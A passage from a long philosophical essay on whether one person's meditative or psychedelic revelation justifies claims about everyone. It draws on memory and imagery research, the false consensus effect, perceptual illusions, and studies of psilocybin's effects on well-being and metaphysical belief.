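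Even completely independent witnesses support only what they agree on, and mystics don't agree on much. Stace found five features in both kinds of experience, but none of them is about what the universe is made of. His extrovertive mystics came closer, since they described an inner life in all things. But one called it life, Bucke called it a Presence and Ramakrishna called it consciousness. The difference between life and consciousness matters to the woman, because a tree is alive and may not be conscious, though Stace thought it hardly mattered. If she keeps only what nearly all of Stace's mystics share, she can say that everything is one, but so could a materialist who thinks that everything consists of the same few kinds of particle.

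## When one person's experience holds for other people

The woman at the retreat has observed only her own mind and made a claim about everyone's. Psychologists have sometimes studied only one person too, and found something that proved true of others. In 1879 and 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied how people forget, testing only himself. He learned rows of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited anywhere from twenty minutes to a month, and then learned them again. If a row takes 25 repetitions the first time and 20 the second, the learner has saved a fifth of the work. Ebbinghaus used this saving, which he preferred to measure in time, to show how much he had retained. He forgot a great deal within the first hour, and after that he forgot at a slower and slower rate.

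He didn't assume that other people forget in the same way. He wrote that he had found his results only once, and couldn't say whether his formula would hold for anyone else. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment, again with a single subject. Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning syllables that sounded Dutch. The paper compares his results with Ebbinghaus's and with those of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication. The savings at three of the seven delays were as follows:

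| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Dros remembered much less than the others after a month. He had learned the lists for that delay near the start of the experiment, when he was learning faster, but correcting for this raises his figure only to about 14%. He may forget more in the long run. All four people forgot quickly at first and slowly later, so Ebbinghaus's results were a good guide to the general shape of forgetting, though a poorer guide to how much a particular person will remember after a month.

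### Few observers, many trials

Researchers who study vision often test only a handful of people but observe each one a very large number of times. Smith and Little (2018) defend this practice in *Small is beautiful*. For example, *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks* describes experiments with five or six participants who each completed 5,940 trials. With so many trials, lucky guesses and lapses of attention mostly average out, so the researchers know precisely how each person performs. As *Replications in Comparative Cognition* explains, each person then counts as a separate experiment, and testing a second person repeats the experiment.

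If only half of all people showed some visual effect, the chance that five people picked at random would all show it would be 1 in 32, so finding an effect in all five is good evidence that it is common. It is much weaker evidence that there are no exceptions. About one man in twelve is colour-blind, but five men picked at random will all have normal colour vision about 65% of the time. A laboratory that tested only those five could publish an account of how men see colour that was accurate for most men but wrong for hundreds of millions.

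The woman's evidence comes from one observer and one trial. Another retreat would give her a second trial, but she still wouldn't know whether her mind is like other people's.

### The breakfast table

People can badly misjudge whether others share their experience, as the English scientist Francis Galton found. In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), he describes asking people to think of their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning, and to say how bright, sharp and colourful their mental image was. He began with scientists because he expected accurate answers from them. To his astonishment, most said they had no such images. They had always thought "the mind's eye" was a figure of speech, and considered him fanciful for believing in it. People he met in general society said they saw distinct images full of colour, and were surprised that he seemed to doubt it.

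Galton then ranked written replies from 100 men, at least half of them distinguished in science or other intellectual work. The man ranked first called his images "Brilliant, distinct, never blotchy". The fiftieth thought his were perhaps half to two-thirds as bright as the real scene. The last wrote "My powers are zero", although he remembered the breakfast table. Another man with dim images could still list the split herrings, the broiled chickens and the stiff pink flowers on the plates. People can evidently describe a breakfast well without picturing it, which helps explain why neither group had noticed the difference.

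Galton seems to have been wrong to conclude that scientists as a class have feeble imagery. Psychologists who later repeated his survey found very few scientists with weak imagery and none without any, and they argued that his own published data didn't support his conclusion either. His evidence that people's imagery differs is much stronger. Psychologists now call a lack of mental imagery aphantasia, and they have described people who report little or no inner speech, the silent voice in which many others think.

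The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Generalizing From One Example* (2009) that Galton found perfectly clear mental images in about 5% of people and none in 3%. These figures are rough because Galton's 100 men were not a random sample, as he warned, and some men without imagery hadn't bothered to reply.

Alexander learned about the survey from a professor, David Berman, who used the name "typical mind fallacy" for the assumption that everyone else's mind works like one's own. Alexander's first reaction was that anyone who denied having mental images must be a fanatic or insane. Berman thought philosophers often make this mistake. He suggested that George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher who held that physical things exist only as ideas in minds, found this theory attractive because he had exceptionally vivid imagery. Nobody can test Berkeley's imagery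 now, but if Berman was right, a person's sense that the universe is mental may depend partly on what sort of mind that person has.

### Who would wear the sign?

People also tend to think that others would act as they do. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. Half of the students were given a board that said "Eat at Joe's", and the rest one that said "Repent". They could refuse and still get credit for taking part. After deciding, each student estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

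| | Actually agreed | Estimate by students who agreed | Estimate by students who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62% | 33% |

The students who refused were badly wrong about both signs. The students as a whole split evenly on "Repent", but both groups thought a clear majority would do as they had done.

The effect is stronger for some things than for others. When Ross and colleagues asked another 80 students about 34 traits, habits and expectations, those who put themselves in a category nearly always thought it was more common among students than the others did. Shy students, for example, thought that 46% of students were shy, while the rest thought 36% were. But half of the 34 differences were small enough to be due to chance, including those for playing tennis and watching television. The difference for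 tennis may have been small because students could see how often their friends played.

### Why one piece of metal is enough

Ebbinghaus's findings about himself turned out to be broadly true of other people, but what Galton's scientists found about themselves did not. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill had asked why one instance is sometimes enough to establish a general rule, while in other cases a great many hardly help. Much of the answer is that some kinds of thing vary more than others.

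The psychologist Richard Nisbett and three colleagues showed in 1983 that people already reason this way about some subjects. They asked 46 students to imagine exploring a remote island, where they found samples of a rare element that conducted electricity and met obese men from a local tribe. The students read about one, three or twenty cases of each, then guessed what percentage of other samples and other men would be the same. The most common guess for the element was 100%, even after a single sample. The students generalized more cautiously about weight from twenty obese men than about conductivity from one sample. When they explained their guesses, 31 of the 46 said that samples of an element are all alike in conductivity, and 31 said that people differ in weight.

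Statisticians can express this with a beta distribution, which represents what someone expects a proportion to be before seeing any cases. It has two settings, a and b, which work like imaginary people already observed: a people with the trait and b people without it. After meeting one real person with the trait, the chance that the next person has it too is:

(a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1)

The settings can be fractions. We use very small settings when we expect nearly everyone to be alike but don't know in which way, just as we expect samples of a new metal to either all conduct electricity or all not conduct it. We use large settings when we already know people vary.

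| Belief beforehand | a and b | Chance the next person is the same, after one case | After twenty cases, all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone is the same | 0.01 and 0.01 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| No idea how much people vary | 1 and 1 | 67% | 95% |
| About half of people have the trait | 10 and 10 | 52% | 75% |

Before the first case, the chance was 50% in every row. The rows differ in how much one case can add. If we already know that a trait varies, twenty people who all share it tell us less about other people than one person does when a trait hardly varies. Ebbinghaus had some reason to expect that other healthy memories would fade roughly as his did, though he was right not to assume it. Galton's scientists had no good reason to think that everybody's inner life was the same, since they had never compared their experiences.

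This makes the students with the sandwich boards look more reasonable. According to the second row, students with no idea what others would do should expect 67% of the others to agree if they agreed themselves, and 33% if they refused. The actual students' average estimates were 62% and 33%. A gap between the two groups therefore needn't be a mistake, because each student has observed only their own decision, and those decisions differed. But the students had lived among one another for months or years, so they should have known more. A student who had already watched ten people agree and ten refuse would learn little from their own choice. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* reports that the effect persists even when people have accurate information about others, which is harder to defend.

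The formula also assumes that the cases are a fair sample. Alexander was shocked by a survey in which about two-thirds of high-school students had cheated on tests and about a third had shoplifted. He had done neither and didn't know anyone who had. Asking twenty friends would not have helped him much, because people choose friends who resemble them. For the same reason, the woman can't learn much about humanity by asking the other people at the retreat.

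People can give a vivid personal experience more weight than better evidence. Nisbett's group described a student choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first were happy there, while his friends at the second had many complaints. He spent a day at each and much preferred the second. Of the people who read this story, 74% advised him to go to the second college. Among others who read a version in which he had picked what to see on each campus at random, only 56% did. The random choice made his visits a fairer sample, but it also reminded readers that they were a sample. The woman's twenty minutes are also a small sample, even of her own life.

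### Three claims about the self

Her sentence "Nobody has a lasting self" can combine three claims, which need different evidence.

The first claim is "My sense of self can stop." One case is enough to show that something is possible, and her experience is one. She may have misremembered it, but the claim doesn't depend on whether other people have had the same experience.

When the woman says "Anyone's can", she means that other people's sense of self can also stop while their experience continues. The claim would be obviously true if it included general anaesthesia, which stops almost anyone's sense of self by stopping all experience. Her own case should raise our estimate of how many people this could happen to, but we don't know which row of the table to use. The many similarities between human brains are a reason to expect a method that works on her to work on others, but Galton's survey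 is a reason to expect inner lives to differ.

More reports from meditators would be of limited help, because people who go on retreats have chosen to go, those who get nothing from them may leave early, and the teacher may have told the rest what to look for. A better study would recruit people with no interest in meditation, teach them a technique without saying what it is supposed to do, and count everyone who started. If 30 out of 100 lost their sense of self, this would show that the experience was fairly common, but not that the other 70 could have it, even if a teacher said they only needed more training.

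Even if everyone lost their sense of self, that would not show that there never was a self, because their selves might still have been there unnoticed.

The evidence she needs depends on what she means by a self. If she means a stable character, psychologists could compare how friends described the same people twenty years apart. If she means continuous memory, she has some evidence against her claim, because she remembers the evening and still knew afterwards that she had a brother. If she means a soul, no survey or memory test would settle the matter, so she would need a philosophical argument.

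The weak step in this third claim is the inference from the woman losing her *sense* of a self to her not having one. Generalising from her to other people is easier. If someone proved that she had no soul, it would be very strange if everyone else had one. Having a soul seems more like conducting electricity than like being overweight, in that we expect it of all human beings or none.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar leap from his own mind to other people's in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that whenever he looked for his self, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or pain. He allowed that someone else might find something simple and lasting, and said he couldn't argue with such a person. Then, setting aside a few metaphysicians, he declared that the rest of mankind were nothing but bundles of perceptions. He was probably teasing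 the metaphysicians, but Galton's survey gives us reason to take his concession literally. Hume's failure to find a self may show something about all minds, or only what he noticed in his own.

### An illusion that almost everyone shares

Even if everybody who looked inward found the same thing, they could all be mistaken. A well-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, named after the German sociologist who described it in 1889. Two lines are the same length, but one has an ordinary arrowhead at each end and the other has its arrowheads reversed, so that the fins spread outwards. The second line looks longer, even to people who have just measured both.

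Psychologists long believed that this illusion depends on where a person grows up. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and his colleagues showed it to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. The illusion was strong among Americans in Evanston, Illinois, but much weaker in many other places. The San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, seemed not to see it at all. Segall and his colleagues suggested that people learn to see the illusion by living among right-angled buildings. If so, people in Evanston who assumed that everyone sees it would, like Galton's scientists, be mistaking a local peculiarity for human nature.

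Amir and Firestone (2025) argue in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that the theory is almost certainly false. In one experiment they cite, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish then saw the two equal lines of the illusion, they preferred the one with the outspread fins. In another study, surgeons in India operated on nine children who had been blind from birth because of cataracts. Within hours of first seeing clearly, all nine saw the illusion in every version they were shown. People who have always been blind also experience it when they run their fingers along raised lines.

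Amir and Firestone say the older evidence from different cultures is less consistent than textbooks suggest. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the illusion was stronger among two peoples of the Indian jungle than among the English. Schooling doesn't seem to explain the differences between cultures. A study described in PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* found no sign that being able to read affects how people see illusions, including this one.

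People from different cultures may see other illusions very differently. For example, people can see either rectangles or circles in the Coffer illusion. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of British and American participants saw only the rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia saw only the circles or saw them first. A later version of this research, *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, tested many more illusions, including some that researchers had assumed were universal, and again found large differences.

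Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* cautions that nobody has shown that buildings cause the difference in the Coffer illusion. It also describes a comparison of people in China and the United States that found no strong difference in an illusion about the size of circles, although the Chinese participants said more about the background when they described pictures. The evidence for a shared human way of seeing is therefore good for the Müller-Lyer illusion but poor for the Coffer illusion, so researchers have to examine each case separately.

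If Amir and Firestone are right, nearly everyone who looks at the two Müller-Lyer lines wrongly sees one as longer. Asking another thousand people would only make us more confident that the next person will see it that way too. We know the lines are equal because we can measure them with a ruler. With the Coffer pattern, by contrast, people can see different things without anyone being wrong, because the picture contains both the rectangles and the circles.

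This makes it harder to use ordinary experience against the woman. She and her husband can't find out which of the two experiences is accurate by counting the people who have each one. He might say that there must be a lasting self because almost everybody feels that they have one, but that feeling could be a shared illusion, as Letheby believes it is. She might say that there is no self because everybody who meditates for long enough stops feeling that they have one, but that could also be a shared illusion, produced by what long meditation does to a human brain.

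### What suits one person

Suppose the woman also came home convinced that silence is what makes life worth living. Jylkkä and colleagues found that when people write about such insights, it can be hard to tell whether they mean "this matters to me" or "this matters". The woman herself may not have noticed the difference.

Alexander gives an example from living with a housemate. He can't sleep, study or think when there is noise, and when he complained about hers, she told him that he was oversensitive and should mellow out. She was very neat and shouted at him for leaving things out of place, and he told her to mellow out too. Each of them saw their own need as a plain fact and the other's as a quirk. It didn't occur to him until later that she might need order as badly as he needed quiet.

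Similarly, in the sandwich-board experiment, students who had refused to wear the sign drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who had agreed than about someone who had refused. Students who had agreed drew only slightly stronger conclusions about the person who had refused. If the woman's husband is bored by silence, she may likewise decide that he is shallow or afraid of his own thoughts, when he may only be different from her.

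When Alexander became a schoolteacher, he avoided the methods he had hated as a pupil and tried the creative ones he would have loved. They failed completely, and the methods that worked were close to the ones he had disliked. He had assumed that his own teachers were bad at their jobs, but now he realised that he had been an unusual pupil. His class's reactions showed him his mistake, whereas people who recommend a way of life to their friends often hear only from those who liked it.

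Two people can reach opposite conclusions about what suits them and both be right, but this isn't possible for conclusions about how the world is. If a metal conducts electricity for a woman, it also conducts electricity for her husband. But silence may restore her and make him miserable. Her insight about silence would still be true of her, and it becomes doubtful only when she applies it to other people.

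People are more alike in some needs than in others. Someone with a toothache can know without asking that other people would dislike it too, and hardly anyone thrives without sleep. But people differ so much over solitude, ambition, children and religion that what makes one person happy is a poor guide to what would make another happy.

Some convictions about value don't depend on what suits anyone. If the woman had come home certain that cruelty is wrong, a man who enjoys being cruel would not be an exception to her rule, though a man who hates silence is an exception to her advice. Whether she is right about cruelty doesn't depend on how many people agree, so she would have to defend the conviction with moral reasons. Her husband can investigate her view of silence more easily, by trying a weekend of it. If he is miserable, he can go home, but that wouldn't show that she was wrong to stay.

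## Whether an experience that does good is thereby shown to be true

Suppose the woman rang her brother the week after the retreat, and by summer she was sleeping well and visiting him every month. Friends who think her idea about the universe is nonsense may still admit that the retreat did her good. She may answer that an insight can hardly be false if it has helped her so much.

Religious people have long cited the good effects of an experience as evidence that it is true. Teresa of Avila, who judged her visions partly by their effects on her character, told critics that these effects were like jewels a visitor had left in her hands. William James quoted her answer with approval in the first lecture of the *Varieties*.

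### James's test by fruits

James took his rule from the Gospels: "By their fruits ye shall know them, not by their roots." He used it against writers who thought they had discredited St Paul's vision on the road to Damascus by calling it an epileptic seizure.

Moral helpfulness was only one of William James's criteria for judging a religious experience. He also asked how immediately convincing the experience was and how well it fitted with everything else we have reason to believe, so a helpful belief could still fail. He judged the effects of such experiences by ordinary human standards too, and didn't always approve of them. He admired the charity of many saints but had little patience with Aloysius Gonzaga, whose devotion to purity made him avoid being alone with his own mother.

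In his concluding lecture, James argued that something real happens in prayer, because people come away changed. "God is real since he produces real effects," he wrote. But he was careful about what these effects could establish. He thought the larger power that people feel helping them is, at least on its nearer side, their own subconscious mind. He called anything they say about its farther side an "over-belief", a personal addition, and the woman's claim about the universe would be one.

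James went further in *Pragmatism* (1907), where he wrote that if the hypothesis of God works satisfactorily in the widest sense of the word, it is true. Bertrand Russell replied that the hypothesis of Santa Claus works satisfactorily too. This is a little unfair, because for James a belief had to work alongside all our other beliefs, and a child who finds the receipts for the presents has evidence that conflicts with believing in Santa Claus. But if that conflict is what rules out Santa Claus, the happiness he brings has very little to do with whether he exists.

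### When a benefit is evidence

False beliefs can console people as well as true ones can. A mother whose son's boat has disappeared may sleep better because she believes he has reached an island, but her better sleep is not evidence that he has.

Sometimes, though, a benefit is evidence that a belief is true. Suppose a doctor suspects that a cough is bacterial and prescribes an antibiotic. If she is right, the patient has a 90% chance of recovering within a week. If the cough is viral, the chance is 60% even though the antibiotic does nothing. Recovery within a week is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the cough is bacterial, so it slightly supports her diagnosis. The antibiotic helps only if she is right about the bacteria, whereas the mother's belief can help her sleep whether or not there is an island.

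The woman's claim about her brother is a little like the diagnosis. If shame was keeping her away, facing it should bring more relief than if she had just been bored by him. But the thought that everything is consciousness, and that nothing is ever quite lost, could comfort her just as much if the universe were made of matter.

James could reply that if a higher power really does help people, we should expect more good to come of prayer than if there is none. He would be right, so the good is some evidence for such a power. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same good would come about without one. If taking a capsule can produce much of the same good, materialists have reason to expect it too, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 and the evidence weakens.

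### What the capsule does

The modern evidence begins with studies from 2006, 2008 and 2011 by Roland Griffiths and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. According to Blaise, most volunteers who took psilocybin for the first time in these studies rated the session among the ten most meaningful events of their lives, and still did so 14 months later. In one study, 94% put it in their top five.

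Griffiths's group then studied patients with life-threatening cancer. Six months after treatment, depression had responded in 78% of them and anxiety in 83%. By then every patient had received a full dose, so the researchers no longer had an untreated group for comparison. In a small Johns Hopkins study of smokers, 80% had quit six months later, as breath and urine tests confirmed. They all knew they were taking psilocybin, and had also had therapy to help them quit.

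Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues (2026), in *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use*, studied 28 healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic. The researchers gave them 1 milligram of psilocybin, too little to have a noticeable effect, and a month later 25 milligrams, a high dose. After each session the volunteers filled in one questionnaire about psychological insight and another about well-being. The table shows how much higher they scored after the high dose than after the low one, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread).

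| | Next day | Two weeks | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological insight | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Well-being | not measured | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The differences were large for insight and moderate to large for well-being. After a month, well-being was 4.7 points higher on a questionnaire of 14 statements, each rated from one to five. People who reported more insight on the day after the high dose tended to gain more well-being over the month.

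It is very difficult to blind such a study, which means keeping people from knowing which treatment they have had. Lyons and colleagues told the volunteers only that they would get some dose of up to 25 milligrams each time. But all except one called the high-dose session the most unusual state of consciousness of their lives, while most found the low dose no stranger than an ordinary day, so they could almost certainly tell the doses apart. Anyone who had hoped for a life-changing experience knew when they had had it, and this knowledge may itself have raised the scores. Everyone also took the doses in the same order, because the researchers expected the effects of the high dose to last.

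The Johns Hopkins group had tried to get round the problem in 2006 by comparing psilocybin with methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant whose effects people can also feel. This helps somewhat, but few people who have lost all sense of space and time will think they were given Ritalin.

Some of the improvement is probably due to psilocybin, since the same volunteers felt no better a month after taking 1 milligram in the same room with the same music. But even a perfectly blinded trial would show only that the drug does people good. The insight questionnaire recorded how much insight people felt they had gained, and nobody checked whether those insights were true.

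### How many people change their minds about reality

We need to know how often people acquire new beliefs about reality before asking whether those beliefs produce the benefit. The answer depends heavily on how researchers ask.

Retrospective surveys find large changes in belief. In 2020, Alan Davis and colleagues surveyed people who had seemed to meet some being after inhaling DMT. *Navigating groundlessness* reports that half of those who had been atheists before the experience said they no longer were. In a 2019 survey by Griffiths and colleagues of people who felt they had encountered God, more than two-thirds of those who had been atheists said the same.

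*Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* (Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern, 2024) describes two more surveys of this kind, by Sandeep Nayak and colleagues. Participants looked back on a single psychedelic experience that had changed their beliefs. They recalled becoming more willing to attribute consciousness to animals, plants and even objects, and believing more strongly in spirits and in a mind separate from the body. They did not recall believing more strongly that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

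Nayak's group later questioned people before and after they took a psychedelic. This time, Blaise reports, the group found little or no change in whether people believed in God or thought of mind and body as separate.

The surveys and the later study can both be right. Someone who asks only about belief-changing experiences will hear only about changed beliefs. Suppose 1,000 atheists take DMT and 100 of them seem to meet a being. Of those 100, 50 stop being atheists, and so do 10 of the other 900. A survey of only those 100 would find that half stopped being atheists, but a study of all 1,000 would find that 6% did.

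Memory may also exaggerate the change. People who describe their conversion have some reason to remember themselves as firmer unbelievers than they were, and a retrospective survey has no earlier answers to check their memories against.

Studies that follow people forward in time have their own weaknesses. Many participants drop out, and those who volunteer have often taken psychedelics before, so their beliefs may already have changed. If some people become believers while others lose their faith, the average can also stay the same even though individuals' beliefs change a lot.

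Prospective studies don't all agree either. Timmermann and colleagues (2021) questioned one group before and after they took psychedelics, and another group within a controlled clinical trial. People in both groups moved away from the view that everything is physical. The changes lasted up to six months and were associated with better mental health. The trial is fairly good evidence that psilocybin can shift beliefs. Many in the other group attended ceremonies, where the people around them may have influenced their beliefs, which might explain part of the disagreement with Nayak's results.

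### The Comforting Delusion Objection

In 2015 the journalist Michael Pollan wrote in the *New Yorker* about cancer patients whom psilocybin had relieved of their fear of death. One came away convinced that there is another reality after death. Pollan asked whether the therapy was "simply foisting a comforting delusion on the sick and dying".

Letheby (2021), in *Naturalistic Entheogenics*, turns the question into an argument:

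1. Naturalism is true.
2. If psychedelic therapy is bad for what patients know and believe, we should hesitate to recommend it.
3. If naturalism is true, psychedelic therapy is bad in this way.
4. Therefore, we should hesitate to recommend it.

There are three usual replies. Some people, including the scholar of religion Huston Smith, reject naturalism and say that patients really meet a greater reality. The philosophers Owen Flanagan and George Graham reject the second step, since they think it matters much more whether patients live better than whether the experience is true. Andrea Lavazza accepts the argument and its conclusion.

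Letheby finds the first two steps plausible but rejects the third. He argues that even if no cosmic mind exists, the therapy doesn't work mainly by persuading people that one does. Some patients recover without such a vision and talk instead about seeing their own lives more clearly, letting out grief or feeling close to other people. One smoker said that for a few seconds he had been himself without any defining characteristics, which made him realise that he wasn't "a smoker".

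This seems to conflict with the finding that patients who have mystical experiences tend to benefit most. Letheby replies that researchers identify those experiences by questionnaire, and a person can score highly by reporting unity, peace and timelessness without seeming to meet anything supernatural. Pollan took psilocybin, scored high enough to count as having had a mystical experience, and remained a naturalist.

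Other cases are harder to classify. Letheby quotes the story of Lisa, a woman in her fifties who took psilocybin in a study of treatment for problem drinking. She heard an inner voice tell her that she was "a perfect creation of the universe", and felt that everything in existence was one and was made of love. The voice answered her doubts one by one until she accepted this. Afterwards she criticised herself less harshly, and 54 weeks later she was still drinking less. Letheby uses the story to illustrate how people find a healthier picture of themselves, but Lisa thought better of herself because of what she believed about the universe. A single case can't show whether she would have believed the voice, and improved as much, if it had told her only that she deserved to be looked after.

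Letheby also argues that psychedelic therapy is "epistemically innocent", a term he takes from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. Something is epistemically innocent if it is a flawed way of getting at the truth but also helps people know or understand things they otherwise couldn't. For instance, a patient may keep seeing friends and taking an interest in the world only because he deceives himself about how ill he is, and so he goes on learning things he would have missed in despair. Letheby thinks psychedelic therapy qualifies because of what patients can learn about their own minds.

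His claim is about the therapy as a whole, and it doesn't excuse every belief that people acquire during it. If the woman could have learned about her brother without concluding anything about the universe, what she learned about him doesn't excuse her belief about the universe. An innocent belief can still be false, as the patient's belief about his illness is in the example.

Another reply, from Vintiadis (2024) in *Delusional beliefs and psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, is that such beliefs usually aren't delusions. On Bortolotti's account, a delusion strikes other people as implausible, resists evidence and is central to who the person is. But much of humanity believes there is more to reality than matter. Patients also discuss their experiences with a therapist afterwards, know that they took a drug, and often end up with no new metaphysical belief at all. Vintiadis is probably right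 that "delusion" is usually the wrong word, and the word matters to patients because people look down on those they call deluded. But Pollan's worry doesn't depend on the beliefs being delusions, because a doctor who relieves the dying by encouraging a comforting falsehood still has to justify doing so.

In *Psychedelics and the Limits of Naturalism*, the philosopher Sjöstedt-Hughes challenges Letheby's guess that new metaphysical beliefs contribute little to healing, citing studies published after Letheby's book which suggest that psychedelics do tend to change those beliefs. This weakens the guess only slightly, because a drug can have effects that play no part in healing, as when psychedelics widen the pupils. Letheby made a more specific prediction in *Introduction to Philosophy of Psychedelics*, that changes in metaphysical belief should explain relatively little of the variation in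 how much patients improve.

### Happy idealists

The survey by Jylkkä and colleagues seems at first to be evidence against Letheby. They analysed answers from 629 people who had taken a psychedelic, usually at home and mostly to relax or out of curiosity. People who took psychedelics more often agreed more with a group of statements that the researchers labelled Idealism, and people who agreed more with those statements reported greater well-being. Idealism therefore "mediated" the link between psychedelics and well-being. Materialism did not, and neither did a broader measure of non-physicalist belief.

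In a mediation analysis, researchers estimate how closely psychedelic use goes with idealism, and how closely idealism goes with well-being among people who use psychedelics equally often. They multiply the two figures to get the indirect link, which was 0.019 in this survey. Someone one standard deviation above average in how often they took psychedelics would therefore be about a fiftieth of a standard deviation higher in well-being by way of idealism. The indirect link through psychological insight was larger, at 0.05, but still small.

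Multiplying the figures also can't show what causes what. The researchers asked about everything at one time, and at least three stories would produce the same pattern:

- Psychedelics turn people into idealists, and idealism makes them happier.
- People who already lean towards idealism are more attracted to psychedelics, and are happier for other reasons, such as belonging to a spiritual community.
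- Happy people find it easier to believe that reality is fundamentally good.

Jylkkä and colleagues acknowledge that the causes could run in more than one direction. A cheerful person may find it easier than a miserable one to accept "Love is the fundamental nature of reality", which was one of the eight statements in their Idealism group. Two others were about mind being separate from matter or independent of it, which fits more naturally with dualism, the view that mind and matter are two different things. The people who scored highly may have held a vaguely spiritual outlook, as the researchers suggest, rather than idealism in the philosopher's sense.

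Even if the first story is correct, an effect this small is close to what Letheby predicted. It would also show only that believing in idealism does people good, not that idealism is true.

To the researchers' surprise, people in the survey who reported more psychological insight during their most meaningful session also reported slightly more anxiety and depression. Insights about goals and better ways of living went with greater well-being, while insights about bad habits and avoidance went with less. Perhaps troubled people have more bad habits to notice, but it may also hurt to see oneself accurately. If it does, feeling worse after an insight wouldn't show that the insight was mistaken.

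### Whether good feeling does the work

To illustrate why changed beliefs alone can't explain recovery, Blaise imagines a smoker, Claire, whose beliefs about herself become less fixed during a session. Claire might come to see herself as a non-smoker, or she might decide that she is a true addict and stop trying to quit. Letheby's theory fits both outcomes. Blaise notes that Letheby has since moved away from the idea that recovery comes mainly from a changed sense of self, but she has the same objection to every theory that relies on belief alone.

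Blaise thinks patients also need a good feeling, which would steer such changes in a helpful direction. People in a good mood remember happier things, judge themselves more kindly and find hopeful thoughts more convincing. They are also likely to return to a belief that felt good when it formed. Blaise compares this to research on exercise and meditation, where people kept going if they had enjoyed the activity itself, not if they only felt good afterwards. A depressed man might even still believe he is incompetent, but find it funny and be much better off.

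In one study of depressed patients, reports of "profound inner peace" were among the best predictors of recovery, while anxiety and confusion during the session were associated with poorer results. The standard questionnaire for mystical experience includes a section on positive mood, and Blaise points out that many of its other questions also describe pleasant states. The link between mystical experience and recovery may therefore partly reflect a link between pleasant feelings and recovery.

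Blaise's claim that good feeling is *necessary* is less clearly true, because some people have a terrifying session and are better for it. She replies that in such cases the terror ends in relief, release or new hope. This may well be so, but almost everyone who recovers will report some relief along the way. Her theory would be easier to test if she said how much good feeling is enough and when it has to come.

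If she is even partly right, the woman has a new reason to be careful. The joy she felt on the fifth evening may have both improved her life and made her thoughts seem true. Her conviction and her recovery would then have the same cause, and would occur together whether or not she was right. This is an undercutting defeater for the argument that her recovery shows she was right.

### When a picture of reality collapses

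Some people are harmed by experiences that seem just as revealing. *Navigating groundlessness* reports interviews with 26 people who had struggled with questions about existence after taking a drug, usually a psychedelic but sometimes MDMA or cannabis. They were chosen from a survey of 608 people whose difficulties had all lasted more than a day, so the interviews can't show how common such trouble is. Fifteen of the 26 had felt that they or the world were unreal, eleven had found it very hard to work or study, and five described hopelessness or thoughts of suicide.

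Their beliefs changed in different directions. Eight went from atheism and materialism to a spiritual outlook, including a woman who later became a Buddhist nun. Two who had been spiritual seekers turned towards science or scepticism as a way out of the crisis. Max had taken psilocybin in the mountains with two friends, looking for God and love, and came back with a fear of death he had never had before.

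Twenty-two of the 26 said it helped to do something that brought their attention back to their body or surroundings, such as yoga, swimming or walking barefoot on grass. Max was also helped by deciding that what he had seen was not objectively true, only "true and relevant to me". This may have been wise, but his relief can't show that his terrible vision was false, just as the woman's good sleep can't show that the universe is conscious.

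A vivid revelation may also do harm that is harder to see. Borkel and colleagues worry that it could change a person's standards of evidence as well as particular beliefs. The woman's belief about the universe may never harm anyone, but if she concludes that any thought that vivid must be true, she might also believe a later one that she no longer needs her heart medicine.

One study offers some reassurance that psychedelics don't encourage unusual ideas. In *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms*, Zhou, de Wied and colleagues (2025) asked 654 people who were planning to take a psychedelic about 21 such ideas, including that there is a conspiracy against them or that God has chosen them. Before the session, people who had used psychedelics more in the past held slightly more of these ideas, so a one-off survey would have suggested that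 the drugs encourage them. But four weeks after the session, people held fewer than before. Among those with little previous experience, the average fell from 5.9 ideas to 3.9. Magical thinking, such as trusting horoscopes, didn't change. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people with unusual ideas may be more drawn to psychedelics.

The fall is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group of people who took nothing, and scores on such questionnaires can drop just because people answer them a second time. Only 212 of the 654 were still answering after four weeks. Nearly a quarter of those scored higher for unusual ideas than they had at the start, by 1.8 on average.

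The questionnaire also recorded only which odd ideas people held, so it didn't measure how easily they could be convinced of a new one. Someone may stop suspecting a conspiracy because he is happier, yet be more ready than before to believe any idea that comes to him with a strong feeling of certainty. Researchers could test this by giving people weak evidence for an unfamiliar claim before a session and equally weak evidence for another claim a month later, then checking whether they had become easier to persuade.

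## What happens when one person's revelation is made binding on others

Someone who trusts any thought that feels certain enough may expect other people to trust it too. Locke considered this almost inevitable, because a person who has imposed beliefs on himself without ever asking for arguments won't think of offering arguments to others.

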